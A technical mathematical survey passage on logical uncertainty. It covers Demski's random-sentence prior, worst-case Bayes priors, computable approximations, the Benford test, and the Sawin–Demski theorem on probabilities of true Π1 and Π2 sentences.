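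Hutter and colleagues also describe a more general recipe. Instead of a single model, we can attach to each sentence χᵢ on the list any coherent assignment that gives χᵢ probability 1, and then take the weighted average. Demski's prior has this form. The first sentence that the process keeps is χᵢ with a chance proportional to w(χᵢ), and from then on the process behaves as if χᵢ had been among its axioms. So we have

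P(φ) = m₁P₁(φ) + m₂P₂(φ) + m₃P₃(φ) + …,

where mᵢ is the chance that χᵢ is kept first, and Pᵢ is the random-sentence prior over T with χᵢ added. Where the simple list commits itself to one answer for every remaining question, Demski's prior goes on drawing.

### Maximising the worst-case score

Another proposal treats the choice of a prior as a game against an opponent who picks a model of T. We again give each sentence a positive weight, with a total of 1. The Bayes score is the sum, over all sentences, of the sentence's weight times log₂ of the probability we gave to its truth value in that model. The score is never positive, and giving every sentence probability 1/2 yields exactly −1 in every model. The proposal is to choose the assignment whose worst score over all models is as high as possible.

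Only one assignment can achieve this maximum. If two different assignments both achieved it, we could combine them by taking the geometric mean of their odds for each sentence, where the odds are the sentence's probability divided by that of its negation. In every model, the combined assignment would score the average of the two plus a bonus for each sentence on which they differ. The bonus is the same in all models, so the worst score would exceed the maximum, which is impossible.

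A similar argument shows that the best assignment is coherent, although the rules of the game don't require it. If the assignment broke the splitting rule for some φ and ψ, a small shift in the odds of φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and ¬ψ" would raise the score by the same amount in every model.

To compare this with random drawing, we use the axiom "not both A and B" again and include the sentence N, "neither A nor B". We give A and ¬A weight 1/4 each, and B, ¬B, N and ¬N weight 1/8 each.

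| | A | B | N | Score if A is true | Score if B or N is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random drawing | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 | −0.978 | −0.894 |
| Best worst-case score | 0.397 | 0.302 | 0.302 | −0.926 | −0.926 |

Random drawing does a little better if A is false and a little worse if A is true. The best assignment scores the same in every model. To find it, we start by giving every sentence probability 1/2. Exactly one of A, B and N is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1. They now add up to 1.5, so all three have to fall. To change the score equally in every model, we multiply the odds of A by some factor t and those of B and N by t², because A and its negation together have twice the weight of either other pair. The sum is 1 when t is about 0.657, which gives the values in the table.

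*Worst Case Bayes Open Problems* proposes the same kind of correction for a whole language. A theorem prover prints one statement after another of the form "exactly one of these sentences is true", and a program adjusts the odds after each one. The author asks whether this procedure converges to the best assignment, whether that assignment has the same score in every model, and whether any algorithm approximates it in the limit. The author expects all three answers to be yes.

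A different procedure gives a positive answer to the question about approximation. At stage s, a program takes the first s sentences and rules out every combination of truth values that it can refute in s steps. It then searches for probabilities whose worst score over the remaining combinations is within 1/s of the best possible, a finite calculation. For any fixed k, the program eventually rules out all the inconsistent combinations of the first k sentences. From then on, one option in its search is to use the best assignment's values for those k sentences and 1/2 for the rest, which lowers the worst score by at most the total weight of the rest. This loss can be made as small as we like by choosing k large enough. Any assignment that the program's values approach must therefore have the maximum worst-case score, and since only one assignment does, the values converge to it. The argument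 does not show whether that assignment has the same score in every model.

All three constructions are non-dogmatic, but they guarantee very different minimum probabilities. Since the best worst-case score is at least −1, no single sentence can contribute less than −1. A consistent φ must therefore have probability at least 2 to the power −1/w(φ). For a sentence of 20 bits with weight 2⁻²⁰, this bound has more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. The argument gives only a lower bound, so the actual probability may be much larger.

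| Construction | What we have to choose | Guaranteed probability of a consistent 20-bit sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | weights | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
| Weighted list, shortest sentences first | an order, and a model for each sentence | more than 2⁻⁴² |
| Best worst-case score | weights | 2 to the power −1,048,576 |

### The relation to universal priors over sequences

Demski modelled his prior on the universal prior M, which predicts sequences of bits. M(x) is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with the string x when its program is chosen by fair coin tosses. M is attractive because it dominates every computable way of assigning probabilities to sequences. One prior dominates another if it gives every string at least some fixed fraction α of the probability that the other gives it. If α = 1/1000, for example, the first prior needs at most about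 ten extra bits of evidence to reach the same conclusion as the second.

Demski gives two reasons why M fails when applied directly to logic by numbering the sentences and letting the n-th bit be the truth value of the n-th sentence. First, M does not depend on what the bits mean, so it can leave some probability on the negation of a sentence that follows from what we have accepted. Second, M uses programs that print their bits in order, but a program that searches for proofs does not generally find theorems in the order they are numbered. It may settle sentence 40 long before sentence 3, and may never settle sentence 3.

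To let programs print bits in any order, Demski has them print pairs such as (40, 1), which means that bit 40 is 1. A program might later print (40, 0), so he needs a rule for conflicts. One rule keeps the earliest value, another throws out the whole program, and a third keeps the latest value. The first rule gives a prior that dominates M, and each of the other two gives a prior that dominates the one before it. However, no algorithm can approximate the latest-value prior. None of these priors respects logic, so Demski turned to random sentences.

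To compare the random-sentence prior with these, he writes sequences in logic, using one name for the whole sequence and function symbols for "put a 0 in front" and "put a 1 in front". The string 0011 becomes the sentence that the sequence starts with 0, 0, 1, 1. He conjectures that the resulting prior over strings is exponentially equivalent to the prior that throws out conflicting programs, meaning that each may need up to a constant multiple of the evidence the other needs, not just a constant amount more. The multiple appears because a sentence that describes a program may be several times as long as the program. If it is three times as long, a 100-bit program with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ corresponds to a sentence with weight 2⁻³⁰⁰.

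For the other direction, Demski considers a program that reads random bits as sentences and prints everything that follows from them. This step has a gap, because a program that reads random sentences forever will almost surely reach two that contradict each other. The rule then discards the whole program, whereas the random-sentence process would discard only the sentence that caused the contradiction and continue. Demski calls the development "insufficiently formal" and leaves the equivalence as a conjecture.

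*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* has a firmer result for the variant that draws programs. The paper adds a predicate B to the language of PA, where B(n) means that the n-th bit is 1. One program the process can draw simulates the universal computer on random input and asserts the bits that the computer prints. Nothing in PA restricts B, so these assertions are always consistent, and the variant dominates M.

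M does not dominate the variant in return. Another program asserts, for every sentence φ of arithmetic, that B holds of φ's code number if and only if φ is true. The bits therefore encode a completion of PA with positive probability under the variant. M gives this event probability 0, because random coin tosses almost surely compute no completion. A reply to the post objects that M is defined on finite strings and some programs stop printing, so it is unclear what probability M gives to a set of infinite sequences.

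The difference between the variant and M already shows on finite strings. The variant's total probability for the strings of length n that begin some completion never falls below the positive chance that the bits spell out a completion. As n grows, M's total for these strings tends to the chance that a random program prints an entire completion, which is 0. So for any fixed fraction α > 0, M's total eventually falls below α times the variant's. Demski's original process differs from M in the same way if it starts from PA with B added, because the rules for truth that Gaifman and Snir put into their sentence σ fit into a single sentence, which the process has a positive chance of drawing first.

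## Running the approximation and judging its early values

The random-sentence process keeps a sentence only if it is consistent with everything kept so far, and no algorithm can check this reliably. *Logical Prior Probability* replaces this check with a computable one, which keeps the sentence unless a search of t steps finds a contradiction. The search must be exhaustive, so that with enough steps it would find any contradiction. One run of the program draws sentences until it has kept either φ or ¬φ. The program then starts again with an empty list and a larger t, and its estimate of P(φ) is the share of runs that kept φ.

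The printed program has two small faults. It ends a run as soon as it draws φ, even if the search has just rejected φ, and then counts φ as true. It also never clears the last sentence drawn, so every run after the first would end before drawing anything. Having the program look for φ or ¬φ on the list of kept sentences fixes both.

A run can still get stuck. Suppose finding a contradiction in the list takes 150 steps, but only 80 once either φ or ¬φ is added. With t = 100, the program accepts the list but rejects both φ and ¬φ every time it draws them. The simplest fix is to end each run after a fixed number of draws, k.

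### Two sources of error

With this change, the program estimates the chance that φ is on the list after k draws, with searches of t steps. Repeating the run can reduce the sampling noise as far as we like (10,000 runs give a standard error of at most 0.005). The remaining error is the difference between this chance and P(φ), which comes partly from stopping after k draws and partly from contradictions that the search misses.

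If the consistency check were perfect, one draw of φ would settle it, so stopping after k draws could cause an error only if φ had not been drawn. The probability of that is (1 − w(φ))ᵏ, where w(φ) is the weight of φ, and this bounds the error from stopping. For a sentence of weight 1/1024, the bound is about 0.38 after 1,000 draws, 0.008 after 5,000 and 0.00006 after 10,000. A sentence of weight 2⁻²⁰ needs about ten million draws to reach 0.00006.

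The error from missed contradictions also tends to 0 if we hold k fixed and let t grow. For any ε > 0, there is a finite set of sentences large enough that all k draws come from it with probability at least 1 − ε. This set has finitely many subsets, and each subset that contradicts the theory has a shortest refutation. Once t is large enough for the program to find all these refutations, it makes the same decisions as the oracle in every run that draws only from the set, so the error is at most ε. We can therefore bring the program's value as close to P(φ) as we like by choosing k first and then t. Demski's proof is shorter but similar, and uses the fact that runs with an undetected contradiction become rare as t rises, while consistent runs do not.

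This argument shows that a sufficient t exists but gives no way to find it, because no program can decide which subsets have a refutation. No other proof can supply a computable bound either, because an algorithm that computed a sufficient t for every sentence and every error bound could be used to compute the prior, and no coherent assignment over PA is computable.

### How long a wrong value can last

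Let p be a program that halts after a very long time, and let φ be the sentence "p never halts". PA refutes φ, but suppose the search needs a billion steps to find a refutation. For simplicity, let the process draw only φ and ¬φ, with equal weights. For every t below a billion, the approximation keeps whichever sentence is drawn first, so its value for φ is 1/2. From t = one billion onwards, the value is 0.

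The value does not drift downwards as t approaches a billion. The program would give exactly the same value for a computation that never halts and that PA cannot prove never halts, and in that case 1/2 would be the final answer. In the full process other sentences affect the value, but it cannot come close to 0 early, because any run that draws φ first will keep it, so the value is at least w(φ) until the search finds a refutation.

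Even if we wait longer for longer sentences, any computable rule for how long to wait will leave some sentences with wrong values when the wait ends. If some computable function of the length of φ always gave enough search time, we could decide whether any program halts by searching that long for a proof that it does.

Finding a proof late can also change the values of sentences that PA leaves undecided. In the four-sentence example of the previous section, suppose "not both A and B" is a theorem with a very long proof instead of an axiom. Until the program finds the proof, it treats A and B as independent and gives the impossible combination "A and B" probability 1/3.

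### What counts as a sensible early value

Until the program finds a proof, it treats a theorem like any undecidable sentence. *Logical Prior Probability* presents this as an advantage, since people also have to estimate what they have no time to calculate. But the estimate can be poor, such as the one for the digit of π at position 10¹⁰⁰.

Suppose the process draws only the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" and their negations, and the program can immediately prove that exactly one of the ten is true. If all the sentences have the same weight, each digit gets probability 1/10 by symmetry. But the numeral for 7 in PA is SSSSSSS0, so weighting sentences by length gives small digits higher probabilities. If each S halves the weight, and a sentence has the same weight as its negation, the digit 0 gets a probability of about 0.35 and the digit 7 about 0.012. These values are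 coherent with what the program has proved so far, but they would make terrible betting odds.

A program that converges to a coherent assignment can behave even worse. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence*, it can give a theorem arbitrary values until it finds the proof. If the theorem is about the result of a computation, the program's values may be useless until it has run the computation, and by then nobody needs an estimate.

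A single sentence is a poor test of a program, because any program that searches through all proofs eventually gets every decidable sentence right. The posts in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* propose asking the program harder questions as it gets more time. It passes if its answers approach a sensible value over the whole sequence, even if each answer comes long before a proof.

### The Benford test

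*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a sequence of this kind. Benford's law is the observation that in many collections of numbers the leading digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 1 is the most common leading digit, at about 30.1 per cent, and 9 is the least common, at about 4.6 per cent. The powers of 3 provably follow the law. Six of the first twenty begin with 1, the smallest being 3⁹ = 19,683.

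The test uses powers of 3 that are too large to compute. The notation 3↑k means 3ᵏ. Each additional arrow repeats the previous operation, so 3↑↑3 = 3↑(3↑3) = 3²⁷ = 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of that many threes. Nobody is ever likely to know its first digit. A sensible person asked for a quick probability that this digit is 1 would treat the number as a typical power of 3 and answer log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301.

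For the formal criterion, number all the sentences of set theory, and let sₙ be the number of the sentence "the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1", where ↑ⁿ stands for n arrows. Choose an increasing time limit T(N) that is at least N and at most 3↑ᵏN for some fixed k. A program M takes the number N of a sentence and returns a probability M(N) within a constant multiple of T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N) steps. It passes the Benford test if

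M(sₙ) → log₁₀ 2 as n → ∞.

This limit is taken over a sequence of different sentences, and the program gives a single final answer to each, whereas Demski's program changes its answer to the same sentence over time.

A program can cheat by having the number 0.301 written into it. The authors therefore generalise the test to every sequence of sentences whose truth values look like the tosses of a biased coin. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Set theory must decide every sentence in it, and a program must be able to recognise its members within the time limit. In addition, no quick rule for selecting sentences from the pattern may find a part in which the share of true ones stays away from p. If a program W of K(W) bits selects the sentences, and r is the share of true ones among the first m it selects, then

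|r − p| < c · K(W) · √(log log m) / √m,

with one constant c for all W and all m from 3 upwards. For a million selected sentences, the last factor is about 0.0016. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, the preprint of the same work, prove that real coin tosses would meet this condition with probability 1.

Nobody has proved that the numbers 3↑ⁿ3 form such a pattern. An earlier version of the test, in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, used the Ackermann numbers, which also grow enormously fast but fail to form one. Whenever n is a power of 10, the n-th Ackermann number is too. Its first digit is then 1, and a program can easily pick out these cases. Garrabrant suggests that anyone who doubts a particular sequence replace it with another that seems random enough.

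### An algorithm that passes

The algorithm estimates the probability of sentence N by looking for a suitable reference class, meaning a collection of similar sentences whose truth values it can already find out. It considers every program shorter than log N bits that accepts N within the time limit. One such program, X, defines a possible reference class. Another, Y, picks out a narrower group within it to which sentence N also belongs. The algorithm goes through the sentences that both programs accept, spends up to T(N) steps on settling each one, and stops at the first it cannot settle. Let Q be the number settled and F the share of these that are true. A proposed probability P then gets the score

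max( K(X), |F − P| · √Q / (K(Y) · √(log log Q)) ).

A low score means X is simple and P is close to the observed share. For each P and Y, the algorithm uses the X with the lowest score. It then rates each P by the Y that gives the worst result and returns the best-rated P among 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1.

To prove that this works, let sentence N belong to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. With Z as the reference class and P close to p, the score stays below some constant C for every Y, because no Y selects a part of the pattern where the share is too far from p. The best P therefore has a rating below C. Now take Z as Y and suppose that P differs from p by at least ε. Any X longer than C bits gives a score above C. Only finitely many X are shorter, and for each of them the factor √Q raises the score past C as the algorithm settles more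 cases. So for large enough N, the algorithm must return a value within ε of p.

The running time is proportional to T(N) · N⁴ · log T(N). The four factors of N come from trying about N values of P, up to N programs for each of X and Y, and up to N earlier sentences. The remaining factor, T(N) · log T(N), is the time each simulation takes. Sentences of 20 bits have numbers up to about a million, so one estimate could take 10²⁴ simulations. The authors concede that the algorithm is of no practical use.

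The guarantee is also very weak for the Benford sequence. Real computers can settle only its first two cases, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987, and neither begins with 1. An algorithm that learned from this sequence alone would need an unimaginably large N before it had enough cases to get near 0.301. Like Demski's program, it gives the right answer in the limit but no useful information about when. Passing the test is still an achievement, since *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* reports that an earlier attempt, modelled on prediction with the universal prior M, failed.

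The algorithm is not designed to be coherent. Its answers to ψ, ¬¬ψ, ¬¬¬¬ψ, ... tend to 1 if set theory proves ψ and to 0 if it refutes ψ, since these equivalent sentences form a pattern with probability 1 or 0. If ψ is undecidable, the answers might never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues ask whether a program could pass the generalised test and also have its answers along such sequences approach a coherent assignment. *Inductive Coherence* gives an algorithm that approaches coherence but does not show that it passes the test. *Logical Induction* (2016) extends this work with beliefs that become coherent in the limit.

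### When nine instances in ten are true

At a workshop in December 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley looked for properties beyond coherence that a good prior should have. Hahn lists four for a mathematician who keeps only a finite set of sentences in mind. The prior should be computable, with a quick way to approximate the effect of a new axiom. It should approach a coherent limit as the set grows, whatever order the sentences are added in. A sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2⁻ˡ unless coherence rules it out. And if someone learns that 90 per cent of a long series of otherwise unrelated sentences are true, each should have a probability of about 0.9.

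Paul Christiano noticed that the random-sentence prior seems to fail the last requirement. Let B(1), B(2), …, B(10¹⁰⁰) be unrelated sentences, exactly 90 per cent of them true. The process decides each one by a fair coin toss until it has made 10⁹⁹ of them false, the most allowed. This takes about 2 × 10⁹⁹ sentences, after which it must make the other 8 × 10⁹⁹ true. Short sentences tend to come up first, so they get a probability of about 0.5. If the order were unrelated to length, each sentence would get 0.9.

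Suppose exactly nine of ten sentences are true and the process reaches them strictly in order of length. The shortest is true with probability 1/2, the next with probability 3/4, and the one after that with probability 7/8. The last two are each true with probability 511/512. The average is 0.9, as it must be, but few of the individual values are close to it. A huge number with a short description is affected in the same way. Hahn's example is the last hundred digits of the integer part of π times a tower of four sevens. This number has no connection with B, yet it is a likely exception under the prior.

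Hahn speaks of conditioning on the 90 per cent statement, but this calculation uses it as an axiom, and the difference matters for ten sentences. If we toss ten fair coins and keep only the cases with exactly nine heads, each coin has probability 0.9 of being heads.

For 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, however, conditioning does not remove the problem. Fair tosses would make exactly 90 per cent of the sentences true with a probability of roughly 2 to the power −5 × 10⁹⁹. The process is far more likely to draw the 90 per cent statement itself near the start, even if its weight is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and from then on the statement works like an axiom. The process might also draw another short sentence that implies it, such as "B holds of exactly the numbers not divisible by 10", in which case a number's last digit determines whether B holds of it. The probability of a short instance is therefore an average over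 such possibilities. It need not be exactly 0.5, but there is no reason for it to be 0.9.

Hahn reports three ideas for a repair, none of them worked out. Christiano suggested choosing the prior that maximises a weighted measure of uncertainty like entropy (the printed formula is missing a minus sign, so maximising it as written would favour certainty). Another idea was to draw sentences in groups, or to favour sentences that allow a shorter description of the rest. Hahn thought the most promising idea was to replace "90 per cent of the instances are true" with "an instance drawn according to the weights is true with probability 90 per cent". The language would then need symbols for its own weights, and the definition of coherence would have to cover them.

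### Drawing programs instead of sentences

The variant in *Inductive Coherence* addresses a different weakness of the early values. It feeds random bits to a universal computer and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process keeps all of it. Otherwise, it discards the list and draws again.

The variant draws lists so that it can use theorems that a program can print much faster than anyone can prove them. Suppose a program L prints only theorems of PA, but the proofs soon become too long to find. In a language that can express the claim, the original process might draw "everything L prints is true" and so accept all these theorems. But it might draw "L prints something false" first. If PA cannot refute this, the process keeps it and must permanently reject the claim that everything L prints is true.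 *Why the Modified Demski Prior Is Better Than the Original* explains why nothing can exclude L in the variant. A list can exclude L only by contradicting a sentence that L prints, and no consistent list contradicts a theorem. Even "L prints something false" is compatible with all of L's actual output, because in a non-standard model L can print the false sentence after a non-standard number of steps.

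So with probability 1, the process eventually draws L and keeps its entire output. The approximation can now accept a theorem on L's list before finding a proof, although the theorems' final probabilities are 1 under either prior.

At stage n, the approximation draws 2ⁿ strings of 2ⁿ bits, runs the computer on each for 2ⁿ steps, and searches for contradictions with proofs of length up to 2ⁿ. It also rejects a collection of sentences if, for some φ, it can refute the collection both with φ added and with ¬φ added. This prevents the kind of deadlock that can occur in Demski's program. Even at stage 10, calculating the exact probabilities would require going through 2 to the power 1,048,576 combinations of bits.

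Both errors of the original approximation also occur here. If the code for L takes ten bits, the chance that none of the 2ⁿ strings at stage n begins with it is about 0.37 at stage 10, 0.02 at stage 12 and one in ten million at stage 14. But the program must also find the inconsistency in any earlier list that blocks L, and the time this takes has no computable bound. The proof therefore guarantees only that the probabilities of L's theorems approach 1 along the list, which is part of a property that *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* calls uniform coherence.

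*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* attributes part of the delay to the lists. Even if the process drew only one program and stopped it at the first sentence that truth tables alone showed to conflict with the others, we could not always know in advance how long it would take to approximate the probabilities to a desired accuracy, because the program might still print φ after any deadline we set.

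It is also unclear whether the variant learns frequencies. Garrabrant and colleagues see no reason to expect it to assign probability 1/10 to a distant digit of π having a particular value. Demski argued that the variant also predicts ordinary data worse than Solomonoff induction, which predicts by conditioning the universal prior M on observations.

Demski's argument uses the biased coin of the previous section, where programs that rarely guess outlast those that guess often. Suppose the coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and 100 tosses have produced 30 heads. A program that guesses every toss at random, with the right frequency, has a probability of only 3 × 10⁻²⁷ of matching them all. A program that makes no guesses until toss 101 mainly needs a few extra bits to specify that number, which might reduce its weight by a factor of 10,000. Demski presented this as a proof sketch with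 a gap, because it compares programs that guessed every toss with programs that guessed none. Programs that guessed some of the tosses might have kept the prediction accurate.

Conditioning on the tosses removes the problem, and Demski later explained why in *Modified Demski Prior Problem*. If the process draws a silent program, it must still fill in the first 100 tosses with later draws, and conditioning keeps only the cases where these match the data. The silent program therefore loses about as much weight as the others. The objection holds only if the tosses are added as axioms, because the process then never has to fill them in. It therefore applies to the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 and the digits of π, which follow from the axioms the process starts with.

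## Testing whether the prior learns general statements from instances

Checking more cases of a general claim usually makes people more confident of it, but it cannot raise the claim's probability under the random-sentence prior over PA when the cases are calculations. For each number n, PA proves by calculation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction, so every instance of "PA is consistent" has probability 1 from the start. The negation of that sentence is also consistent with PA, so the negation has probability at least its weight w, and "PA is consistent" has probability at most 1 − w. Conditioning on a million instances does not change this probability, because conditioning on a sentence of probability 1 has no effect.

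Every non-dogmatic coherent assignment over PA gives probability below 1 to any sentence PA does not prove, because the sentence's negation is consistent with PA and so has positive probability. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but unprovable in PA, its probability under the prior never reaches 1.

The computable approximation starts out knowing less, so it can learn a little from instances. Let H be the true sentence "all x have F", and suppose the process draws only H, ¬H and the sentences "0 lacks F", "1 lacks F", "2 lacks F" and so on. Give H and ¬H weight 1/4 each, and give the others weights 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The first sentence that the process keeps decides whether H is true. Once the program has verified the first n instances, it rejects the first n claims of a specific exception, and its value for H is

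(1/4) / (1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾).

This probability is 0.25 before any checks, 0.485 after five and 0.4995 after ten. It never exceeds 0.5 because checking instances can rule out claims that a specific instance is an exception, but not the claim that some exception exists.

The same problem arises with observations. Suppose we add a predicate B to PA for the results of an experiment, and find that B holds of 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let κ be the sentence "some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA, and the least such number is the only one that lacks B". κ is consistent, so the prior gives it positive probability. It also implies B(n) for each numeral n, because PA proves that n codes no such proof. Observing these instances therefore never lowers κ's probability. If "all numbers have B" starts at probability 0.1 and κ at 0.001, the probability that all numbers have B can never rise above 0.1/0.101,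 or about 0.99.

One can defend these ceilings because PA has non-standard models in which the exceptions exist. But Mercier and colleagues describe an empiricist view on which no uncertainty should remain once every observation in the sequence has been made. For the consistency of PA, all the instances are settled before the process draws anything, yet the uncertainty remains.

### Asking only for true Π1 sentences

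The Gaifman condition would remove the ceilings, but over PA it forces each sentence's probability to equal its truth value, which no algorithm can approximate even in the limit. A weaker requirement is that every true Π1 sentence have probability 1. *Universal statements and Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2019) lists as Π1 statements Fermat's theorem, the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that there are no odd perfect numbers, and every true statement that a given program never halts. The consistency of a theory whose axioms an algorithm can recognise is also a Π1 statement. An assignment that met the requirement would therefore give probability 1 to the consistency of PA, to the consistency of PA with that statement added as an axiom, and so on.

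The demand also looks feasible, because the truth values of Π1 sentences are themselves limit computable.

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a rational agent's confidence in a true Π1 statement converges to 1 as it sees more examples, and its probabilities also satisfy "some plausible coherence properties", then some short true Π2 statements must receive arbitrarily low limiting probabilities. They wrote up the result in July 2013, after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released the paper in 2014. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* describes the convergence requirement as one that might seem reasonable. According to the paper's title, the result is restricted to computable distributions that converge, so the limiting probabilities are limit computable.

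The conclusion follows from three assumptions about an assignment P:

- P is limit computable.
- P gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.
- If PA proves that φ is incompatible with a sentence of probability 1, then P(φ) = 0.

The third is a small part of coherence.

### Why some true Π2 sentences get low values

The first step is to show that every false Π2 sentence has probability 0. Let σ be "for all x there is a y with R(x, y)", and suppose it is false. Then some number n has no such y, so "for all y, R(n, y) fails" is a true Π1 sentence and has probability 1. It contradicts σ, so P(σ) = 0. For example, if the twin prime conjecture is false, then "no twin primes lie above n" is a true Π1 sentence for some n, so it has probability 1 and the conjecture has probability 0.

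Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence had probability at least 0.01. A program could then determine in the limit whether a given Π2 sentence σ is true. It would calculate better and better estimates of P(σ), printing "true" whenever the current estimate is above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. The estimates eventually stay above 0.005 if σ is true and tend to 0 if it is false, so the program would settle on the right answer.

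No program can do this for all Π2 sentences. For any program that prints a series of verdicts on each sentence, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Q that is true exactly when the program prints "false" about Q at infinitely many stages. Q is Π2 because it has the form "for every stage s there is a later stage t at which the verdict on Q is 'false'". If the verdicts settle on "true", Q is false, and if they settle on "false", Q is true. So the true Π2 sentences cannot all have probability at least 0.01. The same argument works for any positive bound, which proves the theorem.

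A slightly different sentence has probability exactly 0. Let Z be the sentence "for every k ≥ 1 there is a stage after k at which the estimate of P(Z) is below 1/k". Z is also Π2, and since the estimates converge, it is true exactly when P(Z) = 0. If Z were false, the first step would give it probability 0, and then it would be true. So Z is true and has probability 0. Apart from a few quantifiers, Z contains only a description of the program that approximates P, so Z is short if the program is short.

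Z is an artificial sentence, and the theorem gives no reason to think that well-known conjectures are affected. A Π2 sentence can follow from a Π1 sentence that limits how far one has to search for y. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, gives the example that for every prime there is a larger one. Direct observation cannot refute this Π2 statement. The stronger claim that 4x + 1 is prime whenever x is would imply it, and one calculation refutes that claim, since 5 is prime but 4 × 5 + 1 = 21 is not.

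The corresponding claim for twin primes could be that for every n ≥ 1 there is a pair between n and 1,000n. This is a Π1 sentence, since a finite search settles each case, and it implies the twin prime conjecture. If it is true, P gives it probability 1 and can also give the conjecture probability 1 without violating any of the three assumptions.

### Full coherence makes the demand impossible

By the theorem, an assignment that is right about Π1 sentences must give low values to Π2 sentences. A variant of the diagonal argument shows that an assignment satisfying both coherence conditions in full cannot be right about all Π1 sentences, whatever values it gives to Π2 sentences.

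Suppose P is limit computable and coherent over PA. We define a digit from the estimates of P for ten sentences, "the digit is 0" through "the digit is 9". A stage is settled if, from then on, all ten estimates stay within 0.01 of their values at that stage. The digit is the one whose sentence has the lowest estimate at the first settled stage, with ties going to the smaller digit. This definition refers to sentences about the digit it defines, which is legitimate because a program can reconstruct its own text.

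The estimates converge, so there is a first settled stage. Call it S, and let d be the digit that the rule picks there. "Stage S is settled" is a true Π1 sentence, since one later estimate that moved too far would refute it. PA proves by calculation that no earlier stage is settled, and it also proves the values of the ten estimates at stage S. It therefore proves that if stage S is settled, the digit is d.

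The ten sentences are incompatible with one another, so at least one has probability 0.1 or less, and its estimate at stage S is at most 0.11. The estimate for "the digit is d" is the lowest of the ten, so it is also at most 0.11, and the probability of that sentence is at most 0.12. Since "stage S is settled" implies "the digit is d", coherence requires that "stage S is settled" also have probability at most 0.12, even though stage S is settled and no counterexample will ever turn up.

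A rule with a thousand options and a smaller tolerance lowers the value to about 0.001. So every limit-computable coherent assignment over PA gives arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π1 sentences. Changing the weights or the language of the random-sentence prior cannot prevent this. The result also applies to the limiting beliefs of the algorithm in *Logical Induction*, which are coherent and limit computable.

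The probability that the random-sentence process keeps every true Π1 sentence can be no higher than the probability that it keeps any given one. Those individual probabilities have no positive lower bound, so the probability of keeping them all is 0. The process therefore almost surely produces a completion in which some program halts when it in fact runs for ever.

The three assumptions behind the Sawin–Demski theorem are compatible because the third is much weaker than coherence. The assignment that gives 1 to true Π1 sentences and 0 to all others satisfies all three, so the theorem is not vacuous. This assignment is a poor set of beliefs, since it gives 0 to many sentences and also to their negations. The theorem applies to someone who gives up part of coherence to be right about Π1 sentences but still wants a true sentence to rule out whatever contradicts it.

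### What remains possible

These results concern all the true Π1 sentences at once. Any one of them can have probability 1 under a limit-computable coherent assignment, because we can add it to PA as an axiom and run the random-sentence process over the larger theory. We can do the same with any list of true Π1 sentences that a program can print. But the larger theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the new prior still gives some true Π1 sentence a probability below 1.

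The exact values of the random-sentence prior, like those of any non-dogmatic coherent assignment, still separate true Π1 sentences from false ones, because the true ones have positive probability and the false ones have probability 0. But changing every positive value for a Π1 sentence to 1 would make the assignment incoherent unless other values changed too, and the argument about the digit shows that no limit-computable set of changes would restore coherence.

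Whether a probability below 1 is a fault depends on what else one wants from the prior. *Logical Induction* lists non-dogmatism as a desideratum, meaning that a good reasoner should avoid extreme beliefs about mathematical facts without a basis in proof. By that standard, the random-sentence prior is correct to give the consistency of PA a probability below 1, since PA does not prove it. But non-dogmatism requires only some doubt, perhaps very little, so it does not justify giving a true Π1 sentence a probability of 0.12.

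*Logical Induction* also cites Sawin and Demski for the claim that the proposal of Hutter and colleagues has no computable approximation. Over PA this follows directly, because the Gaifman condition gives probability 1 to all true Π1 and Π2 sentences, and their theorem shows that no limit-computable assignment can do this. Tarski's theorem gives the stronger conclusion that no such assignment is definable in arithmetic, but the Sawin–Demski argument needs only sentences with two blocks of quantifiers.

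### Where the conflict begins

Gaifman and Snir have a similar result. Their sentence σ states that the empirical predicate B holds of exactly the codes of true arithmetical sentences. It is also Π2, and it has probability 0 under every assignment they call definable. But σ is an empirical hypothesis, true in some of their worlds and false in others, whereas Z is a true sentence of pure arithmetic. Z also depends on the program that approximates P, while σ is the same for all definable assignments. Neither theorem is a special case of the other, since Gaifman and Snir's assignments give probability 1 to every arithmetical truth and so cannot be limit computable on all sentences.

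Their work does help locate the conflict. They point out that if an assignment has the right values for arithmetical sentences with m blocks of quantifiers, its complexity on those sentences must be at least level m + 1. Limit computability is level 2, which is just enough for Π1 sentences and too little for Π2 sentences. Their assignment for independent tosses of a fair coin fits this pattern. It has the right values for all of arithmetic but stops being limit computable at the Π2 sentences.

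## Updating the prior as proofs arrive

People change their minds about mathematics when they find proofs, but a coherent assignment over PA cannot represent this, because it gives every theorem probability 1 from the start. As Yuan points out, someone who accepts PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent can condition on the new belief, which excludes the models where PA is inconsistent. Working out another digit of π excludes no models of PA, because the digit is the same in all of them.

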